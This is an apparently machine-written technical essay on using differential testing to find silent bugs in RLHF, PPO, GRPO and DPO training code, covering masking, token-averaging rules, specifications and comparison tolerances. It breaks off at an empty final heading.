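# Differential testing of RLHF and preference-optimization training code

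## Silent errors in preference training and the idea of comparing implementations

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, when the model can already write fluent text. People compare possible responses to a prompt, and the training code uses their choices to adjust the model's weights. That code can contain silent errors, which change what the model learns but raise no exception and leave the run looking normal. Differential testing is one way to look for them. A tester gives the same input to several programs that should do the same thing and treats any difference in their output as a possible error.

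Silent errors are not rare in training code generally. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system that Amazon runs on open-source training frameworks. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent. The paper also cites an older study of 1,000 fixed bugs in deep-learning frameworks, 24.3 percent of which gave incorrect results without a crash. Neither figure is specific to preference training, and both exclude errors that nobody has found yet.

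### Training with and without a reward model

The older form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it at OpenAI to GPT-2, a language model of that time. They showed people a prompt $x$ with four continuations $y_0,\dots,y_3$ and asked for the best one. They then trained a second model, the reward model, to give every continuation a score $r(x,y)$. Its training raises the probability that the scores assign to the continuation $y_b$ that the person picked:

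$$P(b)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

After that the language model itself, called the policy, trains against the scores. The objective, meaning the mathematical quantity that training should optimize, is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $\theta$ is the policy's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the policy assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so the second term is a KL penalty. It penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, and the positive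 number $\beta$ sets its strength. When Ziegler and colleagues removed this penalty, the policy obtained reward by producing strings of repeated words.

The usual algorithm for this step was for years proximal policy optimization (PPO). It works token by token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of a course on RLHF, gives the loss, the number that the code minimizes, as

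$$L_{\mathrm{PPO}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\big(w_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_t\big)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the response. The ratio $w_t$ divides the probability the current policy gives to token $t$ by the probability the policy gave it when generating the response. The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better the outcome after that token was than expected, and PPO needs an extra network, the value function, to estimate the expected outcome. Clipping keeps the ratio within $\varepsilon$ of 1, where $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.1 to 0.2, which removes the incentive for the policy to move far in one update.

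Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the value function. For each prompt the policy generates a group of $G$ responses, and the code compares each response's reward $R_i$ with those of its siblings:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma_R},\qquad S_i=\sum_{t}\min\big(w_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)$$

$$L_{\mathrm{GRPO}}=-\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{|y_1|}+\dots+\frac{S_G}{|y_G|}\right)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

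where $\mu$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, $S_i$ is a sum over the tokens of response $i$, $|y_i|$ is the number of those tokens, and $w_{i,t}$ is the same ratio as before. The KL penalty has also moved. PPO code subtracts it from the reward before it computes advantages; GRPO code adds it to the loss afterwards.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the generation of responses, and it follows from the RLHF objective in a few steps. The policy that maximizes that objective has a known form, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. With two responses in place of four, the reward model's probability for the chosen response $y^+$ over the rejected one $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$,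 where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The prompt term cancels in the subtraction. What remains is the loss that Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation gives:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h^+-h^-)\big)\big],\qquad h^{\pm}=\log\pi_\theta(y^{\pm}\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{\pm}\mid x)$$

The average runs over all preference pairs, and $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the log ratios of the chosen and the rejected response.

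### One batch on its way through the code

The formulas leave many details for the code to settle. In a DPO run, for example, each conversation in a preference pair starts as a list of messages, and a chat template turns the list into one string with markers that show who is speaking. The template used in training may differ from the official one, for instance in how it formats reasoning blocks or tool calls. The model is then trained on a format that it won't be given in use, and Wen and colleagues point out that this mismatch raises no error.

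The tokenizer then converts the string into integers. If the template has already added a beginning-of-sequence token and the tokenizer adds another, every example begins with two.

The mask is an array of zeros and ones that marks which tokens belong to the response when computing the loss. Lambert lists including prompt tokens in the policy loss among the common silent bugs in reinforcement learning code. In plain DPO this mistake has no effect, because both responses follow the same prompt and the prompt's contributions cancel. In a DPO variant that divides by the number of tokens, they no longer cancel because the two responses differ in length.

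The code now needs log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that each model gives to the response tokens. A language model's output at position $t$ predicts token $t+1$, so the code must align the outputs with the tokens by shifting the arrays one position relative to each other before looking up each token's log-probability. If a programmer shifts neither array, their lengths still match, and the code takes every token's log-probability from the wrong prediction.

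If someone swaps the columns of chosen and rejected responses in the loss computation, the loss falls as usual while the policy learns to prefer the responses people rejected. Errors in GRPO can be subtler. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes one in a widely used library, where a single line in a correction to the KL term replaced the per-token ratio with its average over the sequence, and the loss still went down.

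The first loss value of a DPO run can't be used to detect errors in the template, the mask or the shift. The policy and reference model start out identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693, with or without these errors.

A large batch rarely fits in memory, so the code splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before one update, a technique called gradient accumulation. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) describes a common error with losses that average over tokens, where the code averages within each micro-batch and then averages the results. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 response tokens with a mean loss of 2 and another has 90 with a mean loss of 1. The mean over all 100 tokens is 1.1, but the mean of the two means is 1.5, because each token in the first micro-batch counts nine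 times as much as a token in the second.

The optimizer uses the accumulated gradient to update the weights. Different groups of parameters have their own learning rates and weight decay, which steadily pulls weights toward zero. If one group is given another group's settings, training continues but produces a different model.

PPO and GRPO start with an additional stage, the rollout, in which the policy generates responses. A rollout engine such as vLLM or SGLang runs this stage, while a training engine such as PyTorch FSDP, DeepSpeed or Megatron computes gradients and updates the weights. The code stores the log-probabilities from the rollout and recomputes them under the current policy at every training step. Lambert warns that mixing up the two sets keeps the ratio of current to rollout probabilities near 1, so clipping never takes effect. Correct code also gives a ratio of exactly 1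 when a run makes only one update per batch, so this symptom alone doesn't show whether there is a fault.

### The libraries and what lies under them

Most teams take this code from a library. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians, counts Hugging Face's TRL among the most widely used. TRL's DPO trainer wraps Hugging Face's general Trainer class and inherits its methods. OpenRLHF and verl specialize in reinforcement learning. ByteDance maintains verl, while OpenRLHF is not backed by a company. LLaMA-Factory is a toolkit for fine-tuning. DeepSpeed is a lower-level training engine that spreads a model's training state over many processors and can move part of it to the CPU.

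According to Limozin and colleagues, TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory can all run on DeepSpeed, whereas verl does not use it and can run on PyTorch's FSDP instead. A bug in DeepSpeed's CPU-offloaded optimizer, which dropped most micro-batches, could therefore affect all three libraries that run on it. Comparing TRL with OpenRLHF when both run on DeepSpeed can miss such faults because they share the faulty code.

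Many implementations are available to compare. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) traced new methods into seven open-source frameworks, including TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, reached TRL three days after its paper appeared and four other frameworks within a week. All seven now have it. Pan also found that only 48 of 7,075 discussion threads opened in these projects since January 2025 report a training failure. Failures may be rare, but because silent errors give no obvious sign, it is at least as likely that users do not recognize them. It would therefore be unwise to rely on user reports to detect these errors.

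### The sign flip of 2019

The best-known silent error in preference training occurred in the GPT-2 work. In one task, the policy continued a book excerpt, and labelers picked the most positive and happy of four continuations. Under their instructions, sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text counted as strongly negative.

During the project, a refactor (a rewrite that should leave a program's behavior unchanged) flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model pursued negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. Negating the whole quantity $r-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ gives $-r+\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model and so would be expected to produce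 gibberish. Flipping the sign of the KL term again gives $-r-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so the policy seeks the lowest possible score while the penalty still keeps it close to the reference model. This seems to be the only reading that fits what they saw.

Since explicit text had the lowest ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocuous. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when the run had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the same incident and draws the same lesson, that any labeler should have been able to stop the run, just as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

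Comparing the code from before and after the refactor would have caught the bug sooner. For a single response with a score of 2, a log ratio of 5 and $\beta=0.1$, the old version returns $2-0.5=1.5$ and the new one returns $-2-0.5=-2.5$, so the error is visible without a training run. Anyone who had read one sample would also have seen it, but a mask that is off by a few tokens, or a mean of means, leaves a model whose text reads well and is only somewhat worse than it could have been.

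### The missing oracle

A tester normally judges a program by comparing its output with the right one. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behavior of the system under test. For a sorting routine, the oracle only has to check whether the list is in order. But nobody knows in advance which several billion weights a correct preference-training run should end with. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called programs like this, written to find an answer people don't already have, "non-testable."

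Silent errors are hard to detect from training metrics or benchmark scores. *TTrace* (2025), a paper on checking distributed training, warns that loss curves and gradient sizes can look much the same in a faulty run and a correct one. Benchmark scores come late, and a low score alone doesn't show whether the cause is a bug or poorly chosen training settings. Limozin and colleagues got an average score of 48.3 from a model they had fine-tuned with two bugs in the code. They got 48.3 again when they copied another paper's learning rate, batch size and schedule, compared with 53.8 with better settings.

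The published formula is a better guide. A contributor compared code with a specification from DeepSeek and found the GRPO error that Bajaj describes. But a formula doesn't cover templates or rounding, and it can contain mistakes. For example, Ziegler and colleagues print their reward model's loss without a minus sign, so code that minimized it as printed would teach the reward model to give the lowest score to the continuation people liked best.

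Some tools check whether a training run follows expected rules instead of comparing its results with known correct answers. TrainCheck, for example, infers rules from runs that its users trust and tests new runs against them. *torchtest2* (2026), a paper on a related tool, reports that TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within a single training step. Many silent errors can therefore be detected early by checking the right quantity, though the method still needs a trustworthy run to learn from.

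### Differential testing and N-version programming

Differential testing checks a program without a known correct answer by comparing its output with that of other programs meant to do the same thing. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) developed the method for C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. A generator wrote random C programs, several compilers translated each one, and a script compared what the compiled versions printed. The script discarded any case where all the outputs matched. When they differed, the testers cut the program down to the shortest version that still showed the difference, and a person examined it. The method uses computer time to save human effort, because people only have to examine the few cases where the outputs differ.

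A differential test of preference training gives each implementation the same batch, starting weights and settings, then compares their log-probabilities, losses, gradients or updated weights. One step on a small model is enough for many purposes, so the test needs little compute.

McKeeman treated a difference as only a possible bug. The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so two compilers can disagree and both be right. Rounding also produced differences that did not interest him, which he removed by printing only a few significant digits. That fix is harder to apply to training code, because nearly everything it produces is a rounded number and the tester has to decide how many digits count. McKeeman's task was also easier because he had one compiler to test and could compare it with the others. With training libraries, it is often unclear which one should be the reference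 implementation that the tester checks the others against.

N-version programming resembles differential testing but serves a different purpose. Several teams write the same program separately, all versions run together in operation, and a vote decides which output to use when their results differ. Differential testing takes place before use, and a difference prompts an investigation. In Barr and colleagues' formal account, strict comparison across $k$ versions accepts a result only if all $k$ agree, whereas majority voting accepts it if enough of them do. If two of three libraries contain the same mistake, voting selects their wrong output over the correct one. A differential test reports the disagreement, and whoever investigates may find that the outlier was right, but this approach also produces more alarms to investigate. Neither method detects an error that every version makes in the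 same way, a danger that John Knight and Nancy Leveson examined in a well-known experiment in the 1980s.

### The argument in four premises

The case for differential testing of preference-training code can be written as an argument:

1. **Same objective.** The implementations aim to compute the same mathematical quantity.
2. **Visible difference.** An error in one of them changes the output by more than benign differences do, meaning the differences between correct programs that come from rounding, random seeds or the order of arithmetic.
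3. **No shared error.** The implementations do not all contain the same mistake.
4. **A way to tell which is wrong.** When two implementations differ, the tester can find out which of them departs from the objective.

Conclusion: running the implementations on the same input and investigating every difference will expose their silent errors and show which code to repair.

To report a bug from a difference between two implementations, a tester must know that both are meant to optimize the same objective and be able to tell which one is wrong. PPO and GRPO code that put the KL penalty in different places will differ even if neither has a bug. Agreement justifies trusting the code only if errors would be large enough to notice and the implementations don't share them. Comparing the same programs on new inputs may reveal an error that was too small to notice before, but it can't reveal a mistake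 that all the programs make on every input.

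## When two implementations count as the same objective

A shared name is weak evidence that two programs implement the same objective. Two libraries' GRPO trainers can return different losses for the same batch even when neither has a bug.

### Four causes of disagreement

One cause is a coding error, where the code departs from the formula its programmers meant to follow. In the GRPO error that Bajaj describes, for example, the code averaged a ratio that should have stayed separate for each token.

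Programmers also depart from formulas on purpose. For example, TRL's GRPO trainer leaves out the original formula's division by response length and sets $\beta$ to 0, which removes the KL penalty. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation lists both departures and the papers that motivated them.

An unstated default is a setting that applies unless the user changes it and that is missing from the published formula. The PPO formula doesn't limit the loss on a token with a negative advantage and a large ratio, but verl's code caps it by default at three times the size of the advantage. For an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 5, the formula gives a loss of 5 and verl returns 3. Both give 1 on the first update, when the ratio is 1, so a test that covers only that update would miss the difference.

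The remaining cause is ambiguity in the paper. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is commonly computed in two ways. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, dividing the sum of squared deviations by the group size, 4, gives a standard deviation of 0.433 and an advantage of 1.73 for the correct response. Dividing by one less than the group size, 3, gives 0.5 and an advantage of 1.5. verl divides by one less than the group size. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) prints the formula that divides by the group size, although they trained in verl. Unless they changed verl's code, the advantages they trained on were about 3 percent smaller than their formula gives, with 16 responses per group.

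To tell these causes apart, a tester can first use the formula to compute the loss by hand for a few tokens. If the code matches one of several possible readings of the formula, the paper is ambiguous. If it matches none, the documentation may show whether the maintainers departed from the paper deliberately.

Sometimes only a method's inventors know which settings they intended. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a collection of settings for reproducing published methods, notes that the GRPO paper doesn't specify its hyperparameters, so it uses those from a later DeepSeek paper. These include a clipping range of 10, where TRL's default is 0.2. Its source for omitting the KL penalty in GSPO is a comment on a proposed change to verl's code, where few readers of the paper would look.

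### Three ways to average over tokens

Token averaging in GRPO code is a hard case because people disagree about whether one common method is a mistake. The code computes a loss for every token and has to reduce these losses to a single number. Suppose a prompt has two responses, one of 10 tokens and one of 100.

A batch might contain one response of 10 tokens and one of 100. The original formula averages within each response and then across responses, so each token has weight $\frac12\cdot\frac1{10}$ in the short response and $\frac12\cdot\frac1{100}$ in the long one. Averaging over all tokens instead gives each token weight $\frac1{110}$. The code can also divide by a fixed constant, usually the number of responses times the maximum response length. With a maximum of 1,000 tokens, every token has weight $\frac1{2000}$.

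| Rule | Each token, short response | Each token, long response | Whole short response | Whole long response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each response | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Over all tokens | 0.0091 | 0.0091 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| Fixed constant | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Averaging over all tokens and dividing by a constant both give the long response ten times the weight of the short one, but only averaging makes a token's weight depend on the total number of tokens in the batch. If the next batch has responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens, averaging lowers each token's weight to $\frac1{1100}$, while the constant leaves it at $\frac1{2000}$.

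Two programs that both average over all tokens can still disagree when several processors share a batch, because "all tokens" can mean those on one processor or those in the whole batch. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a paper on a medical reasoning model, reports averaging over each processor's local batch only, so its results varied slightly with the local batch size. verl's code can divide by the number of tokens in the global batch, and *Loss Types*, in the documentation for swift, another training library, also describes a count across all processes.

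### The argument that GRPO biases length

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that averaging within responses distorts what the policy learns. A correct response has a positive advantage, and dividing by length gives short responses a larger push per token, so the policy comes to favor short correct answers. When a response is wrong, dividing by length makes the penalty per token smaller as the response gets longer. In the example above, a token in a wrong 100-token response receives a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong 10-token response, so the policy comes to favor long wrong answers over short ones.

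They support this with the standard derivation of the policy gradient. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big(R(y)-B\big)\right]$$

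where $B$ is a baseline such as the average reward for the prompt. Subtracting it doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to 0. Nothing in the derivation divides by the length $|y|$. Code that does so behaves as if the reward were the advantage per token.

Liu and colleagues also looked at the PPO code in five open repositories: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divided the loss by response length, so a differential test comparing them would not have flagged the practice, which predated the GRPO paper.

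Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant and also drops the division by the standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on math problems. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, the comparison can't show how much of the effect came from the length division alone. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides some indirect support, reporting that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it learned from both right and wrong responses than from right ones alone.

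### Error or variant

The case for an error is stronger for PPO than for GRPO. Liu and colleagues write the PPO objective as a plain sum over tokens, and all five repositories are wrong by that formula because they divide by response length. The division also seems unintentional. Liu and colleagues suspect it came from pretraining code, where every sequence fills a fixed-length context, so taking the mean only divides by a constant. In reinforcement learning, response lengths vary, so the same code gives responses different weights.

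But Lambert's course writes the PPO loss with $\frac1T$ in front of the sum, and the repositories are correct by that formula. The programmers did not document which formula they had in mind, and the pretraining explanation is speculation, as Liu and colleagues say.

GRPO's original formula divides by the response length $|y_i|$, so code that does the same follows the paper. The complaint about this division is therefore about the objective, and comparing implementations of that objective can't settle it.

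The alternatives also have drawbacks. Suppose that in the example the 10-token response is correct and the 100-token one is wrong, with advantages of 1 and −1. Averaging within responses gives the two equal total weight. Averaging over all tokens gives the wrong response a weight of 0.909 and the correct one 0.091, so the penalty outweighs the reward ten to one. Dividing by a constant produces the same ratio. Huang and colleagues also call this a bias, meaning that the balance between reward and penalty depends on length, whether or not the gradient is right on average. Liu and colleagues use the word for a departure from the gradient of expected reward, which dividing by a constant avoids, apart from overall scale. Both criticisms can therefore be correct.

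Neither averaging rule was consistently better in Huang and colleagues' experiments. They trained two Qwen models on two sets of math problems and changed only the averaging. Averaging over all tokens gave higher peak accuracy in three of the four settings, by at most 1.3 percentage points. At the last step, averaging within responses gave higher accuracy in three of the four, by up to 2.7 points. Their own proposal averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong responses, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each group.

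Other researchers choose according to the task. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to pick between brief and long reasoning, and uses the average over all tokens so that the long mode, which handles the hardest problems, isn't undertrained. *EviRover* (2026) argues against that average for agents that search and use tools, because repeated searches and failed attempts would lengthen a run and increase its influence on the update. *ARLArena* (2026) treats the rules as different estimators and names these two averages as the most common in practice. Because there are reasoned arguments on both sides, GRPO's averaging rule is better classed as a variant than as an error.

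Secondary accounts of the dispute can mislead a tester. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, blames the length bias on averaging over all tokens and recommends averaging within responses to remove it. He reasons that a long wrong answer spreads its penalty thinly across its tokens, but as the table shows, that happens when the code averages within responses. Averaging over all tokens gives every token the same weight. Following his advice would therefore introduce the bias that Liu and colleagues describe.

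By mid-2026, TRL and verl both averaged the loss over all tokens by default. TRL names the setting `dapo`, after a 2025 training recipe that promoted it, and verl names it `token-mean`. Both libraries offer the constant divisor as an option. A user who runs either GRPO trainer without changing this setting doesn't get the original GRPO loss, and a comparison with code that follows the paper will show a difference even if neither program has a bug. Testers can avoid this by setting both programs to the same rule first, then investigating any remaining difference.

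### Putting every algorithm in one codebase

Another way to avoid accidental differences is to write all the algorithms in one codebase. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) presents a framework with 51 algorithms and compares eight of them across four sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each algorithm has its own loss function, but they all share the same code for model loading, data handling and distributed training.

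The comparison included token-level GRPO, which computes a probability ratio for each token, and a sequence-level form, GSPO, which computes one ratio for the whole response as the geometric mean of the token ratios. "Level" here refers to the ratio, not the averaging. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a 0.5-billion-parameter model that scored 19.6 percent before training reached 32.5 percent with token-level GRPO and 19.9 percent with GSPO. With 1.5 billion parameters, the scores were 58.0 and 39.6 percent, although the 39.6 comes from a GSPO checkpoint after the first of three epochs.

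These gaps are large, but their cause is hard to determine. GSPO's ratio is a geometric mean over many tokens, so it stays close to 1 and needs a much narrower clipping range. Hugging Face's settings are 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with the usual 0.2. An unsuitable range or a coding error could make GSPO lose for reasons unrelated to the method. Running a second implementation of GSPO on the same batch would help to separate these explanations, but a shared codebase doesn't provide one.

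CISPO, another sequence-level variant in the study, scored 0.15 percent on the smaller model and 5.2 percent on the larger, far below the untrained models. Its logged KL divergence was NaN, the value computers return for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Li labels this a pathological failure and attributes the gaps among these variants to the choice of loss. But a NaN is at least as likely to come from a numerical or coding fault as from the loss, and until someone rules that out, the score is poor evidence about CISPO.

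If two algorithms share code and use the same data order, optimizer and evaluation, none of these can explain a gap between their results. In Li's runs at 1.5 billion parameters, none of 19 DPO variants beat the original DPO by a statistically significant margin. Some of the gains reported in the papers that introduced these variants may have come from other differences between codebases, though Li used default settings and did not tune each variant.

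A fault in the shared part, however, affects every algorithm. Li found that the random seed did not change the order of the training data in the supervised and DPO-style runs, and DPO scored exactly 51.18 percent under three different seeds. After a repair, three seeds averaged 49.08 percent with a standard deviation of 0.61. Comparing algorithms could not have exposed the fault, because they all used the same data loader. Li calls it a bug in PyTorch's data sampler, but according to the paper, the sampler uses seed 0 unless the caller supplies another, and the framework never did. The fault was therefore a coding error in the framework, hidden in part by an unstated default in PyTorch.

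### What a specification must fix

A comparison means little until the tester has written down which objective both programs should compute. The specification has to settle at least these points:

- Masking: which tokens enter the loss. For DPO, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves out padding as well as the prompt. Reinforcement learning also needs a rule for responses that hit the length limit. TRL keeps them by default, while its settings for reproducing DAPO drop them.
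- Reduction: how token losses become one number, and over which batch. In DPO the corresponding choice is between summing a response's log-probabilities, as the standard loss does, and averaging them, as some implementations do.
- Normalization: whether to divide advantages by a standard deviation, which formula to use for it, and whether to compute it over the group or the batch.
- KL placement: in the reward, in the loss or nowhere, together with $\beta$ and the estimator.
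- Clipping: the lower and upper limits, any extra cap such as verl's, and whether the ratio belongs to a token or a response.
- Templates: the exact token sequence that the model receives. Before any reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues measured an average math score of 38.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a template, 26.5 with Qwen's own and 0.0 with the one from DeepSeek's R1 work.
- Defaults: the library version and the value of every setting, including those the user never touched.

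Published recipes don't replace such a list. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page lists three changes for Dr. GRPO: dividing by a constant, turning off the KL loss and turning off division by the standard deviation. Hugging Face's recipe covers only the constant and the KL penalty, and TRL divides by the group's standard deviation unless the user disables it. In a group of 16 responses with one correct answer, that division makes every advantage about four times larger. The constant can also differ, because TRL's documentation recommends the maximum response length, whereas verl uses the width of the response array unless the user sets a value. Someone who followed both recipes exactly would find a large difference between the two programs that was not caused by a bug in either loss function.

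## What to compare, and how large a difference counts as an error

Two correct programs with the same objective rarely produce exactly the same numbers. The second premise is that an error changes the output more than benign differences do. Whether this is true depends on which output a tester compares. Token ids must match exactly, but benchmark scores can differ by a point even when both programs are correct.

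### Seven quantities, from cheap to costly

| Quantity | Usual rule | Errors that show | Errors that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ids and masks | Exact match | Wrong template, doubled start token, wrong mask | Everything after data preparation |
| Per-token log-probabilities | Small tolerance | Wrongly loaded weights, unshifted arrays | Wrong loss formula |
| Loss on a fixed batch | Small tolerance | Wrong formula, wrong averaging | Errors that cancel, errors in the gradient code |
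| Gradients | Tolerance above measured noise | Wrong gradient code, faulty accumulation | Wrong optimizer settings |
| Weights after one step | Tolerance above measured noise | Wrong learning rate or weight decay | Wrongly scaled gradients |
| Learning curves | Statistical | Errors that build up over many steps | Small errors |
| Benchmark scores | Statistical | Large losses of quality | Most small errors, and the cause of any gap |

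Token ids and masks are integers, so rounding can't change them and any mismatch is a real difference. Wen and colleagues run every row of their test datasets through a framework's data code on a CPU and require the tokens and labels to equal those produced with the model's official template and tokenizer.

This quick check can catch errors with large effects. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 168,574 clinical questions and answers, once with PyTorch and once with numbat, a separately written framework. The comparison exposed 17 faults. A mismatch in how the programs rendered the text had the largest effect on the model, changing the loss on held-out data by 0.15, about 500 times the effect of the arithmetic faults. The task was supervised fine-tuning, but preference training uses the same kind of templates to render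 text.

The next things to compare are the log-probabilities that each program computes before training. For the untrained model, Tran and Dang got a held-out loss of 3.672389 from both programs, using 32-bit arithmetic throughout. This loss is the average negative log-probability per token, so the match is good evidence that both programs loaded the same weights and data. Comparing token by token is stricter, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average.

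Gradients and updated weights need separate checks because Adam, the usual optimizer, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. On the first step this comes to about $g/|g|$, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient $g$. If a bug makes the loss ten times too large, the weights after one step hardly differ from the correct ones. But if rounding gives one program a gradient of $10^{-7}$ and the other $-10^{-7}$, the two programs move the weight almost a full step in opposite directions. Wen and colleagues avoid both problems by recomputing the update from the framework's gradients in 64-bit arithmetic.

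Learning curves are noisier. Tran and Dang compared held-out losses at 42 points in training and found an average difference of 0.134 percent, or about 0.003. By their figures, the arithmetic faults had changed the loss by only about 0.0003, too little to notice on such a curve. The differences changed sign 12 times, which they interpret as evidence of unbiased noise. Independent noise would change sign about 20 times, so a small systematic difference may remain, although the correlation between neighboring points could also explain the lower count.

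Reinforcement learning adds more randomness. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which comparing mean rewards missed some deliberately inserted faults. It also cites a finding that changing a single bit can alter a run as much as changing the random seed.

Benchmark scores also vary between seeds. In Li's study, the scores from three DPO seeds had a standard deviation of 0.61 points, so the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. A one-point gap between single runs is therefore weak evidence of an error. Averaging over many runs reduces this noise, and bootstrap resampling can estimate the remaining uncertainty, but each extra run takes as much compute as the first.

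### A masking error that leaves the DPO loss unchanged

The loss on a fixed batch is a tempting quantity to compare because it is a single number, but different errors can leave it unchanged. Take a preference pair with $\beta=0.1$, where the log ratios between policy and reference model sum to $+2$ over the chosen response and $-1$ over the rejected one:

$$0.1\times\big(2-(-1)\big)=0.3,\qquad -\log\sigma(0.3)=\log(1+e^{-0.3})\approx 0.554$$

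Now suppose the mask wrongly includes the prompt, and that the log ratios of the prompt tokens sum to $+0.8$. The chosen total becomes 2.8 and the rejected total $-0.2$. Their difference is still 3 and the loss is still 0.554. Because the prompt terms cancel for any weights, the gradients are unchanged too, apart from rounding. (Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, would spoil the exact cancellation.)

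Comparing the masks reveals the error, because every prompt position holds a one that should be a zero. Comparing the two totals separately also reveals it, because 2.8 differs from 2.

In a variant that averages over tokens, the error does change the loss. Suppose the prompt and the chosen response have 10 tokens each and the rejected response has 20. The correct averages are $2/10=0.2$ and $-1/20=-0.05$, and with the same $\beta$ the loss is about 0.681. With the prompt included, the averages become $2.8/20=0.14$ and $-0.2/30\approx-0.007$, and the loss is about 0.686. The difference of about 0.005 is easy to see in 32-bit arithmetic. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, neighboring numbers in this range are about 0.004 apart, so a tester could mistake the difference for rounding.

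### Inputs that make an error visible

The state of the model matters as much as the quantity. The first loss of a DPO run is always $\log 2$, but the gradient at that point is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\Big)$$

This does change if the code drops response tokens or takes their log-probabilities from the wrong positions. GRPO behaves similarly. On the first update, all ratios are 1, the KL term is zero and the advantages in each group sum to zero. If the loss is averaged within each response, it is therefore zero whether or not the log-probabilities are right, and only the gradient can reveal a mistake in them.

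Some errors change the result only when token counts or ratios vary within a batch. Code that wrongly takes a mean of micro-batch means gives the right answer if every micro-batch has the same number of response tokens. Similarly, averaging the ratios, as in the GRPO error that Bajaj describes, makes no difference while all ratios are 1. But if two tokens have ratios of 0.8 and 1.2 and KL terms of 0.1 and 0.3, the correct sum is $0.8\times0.1+1.2\times0.3=0.44$, while the faulty code returns 0.40.

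### Why correct programs differ

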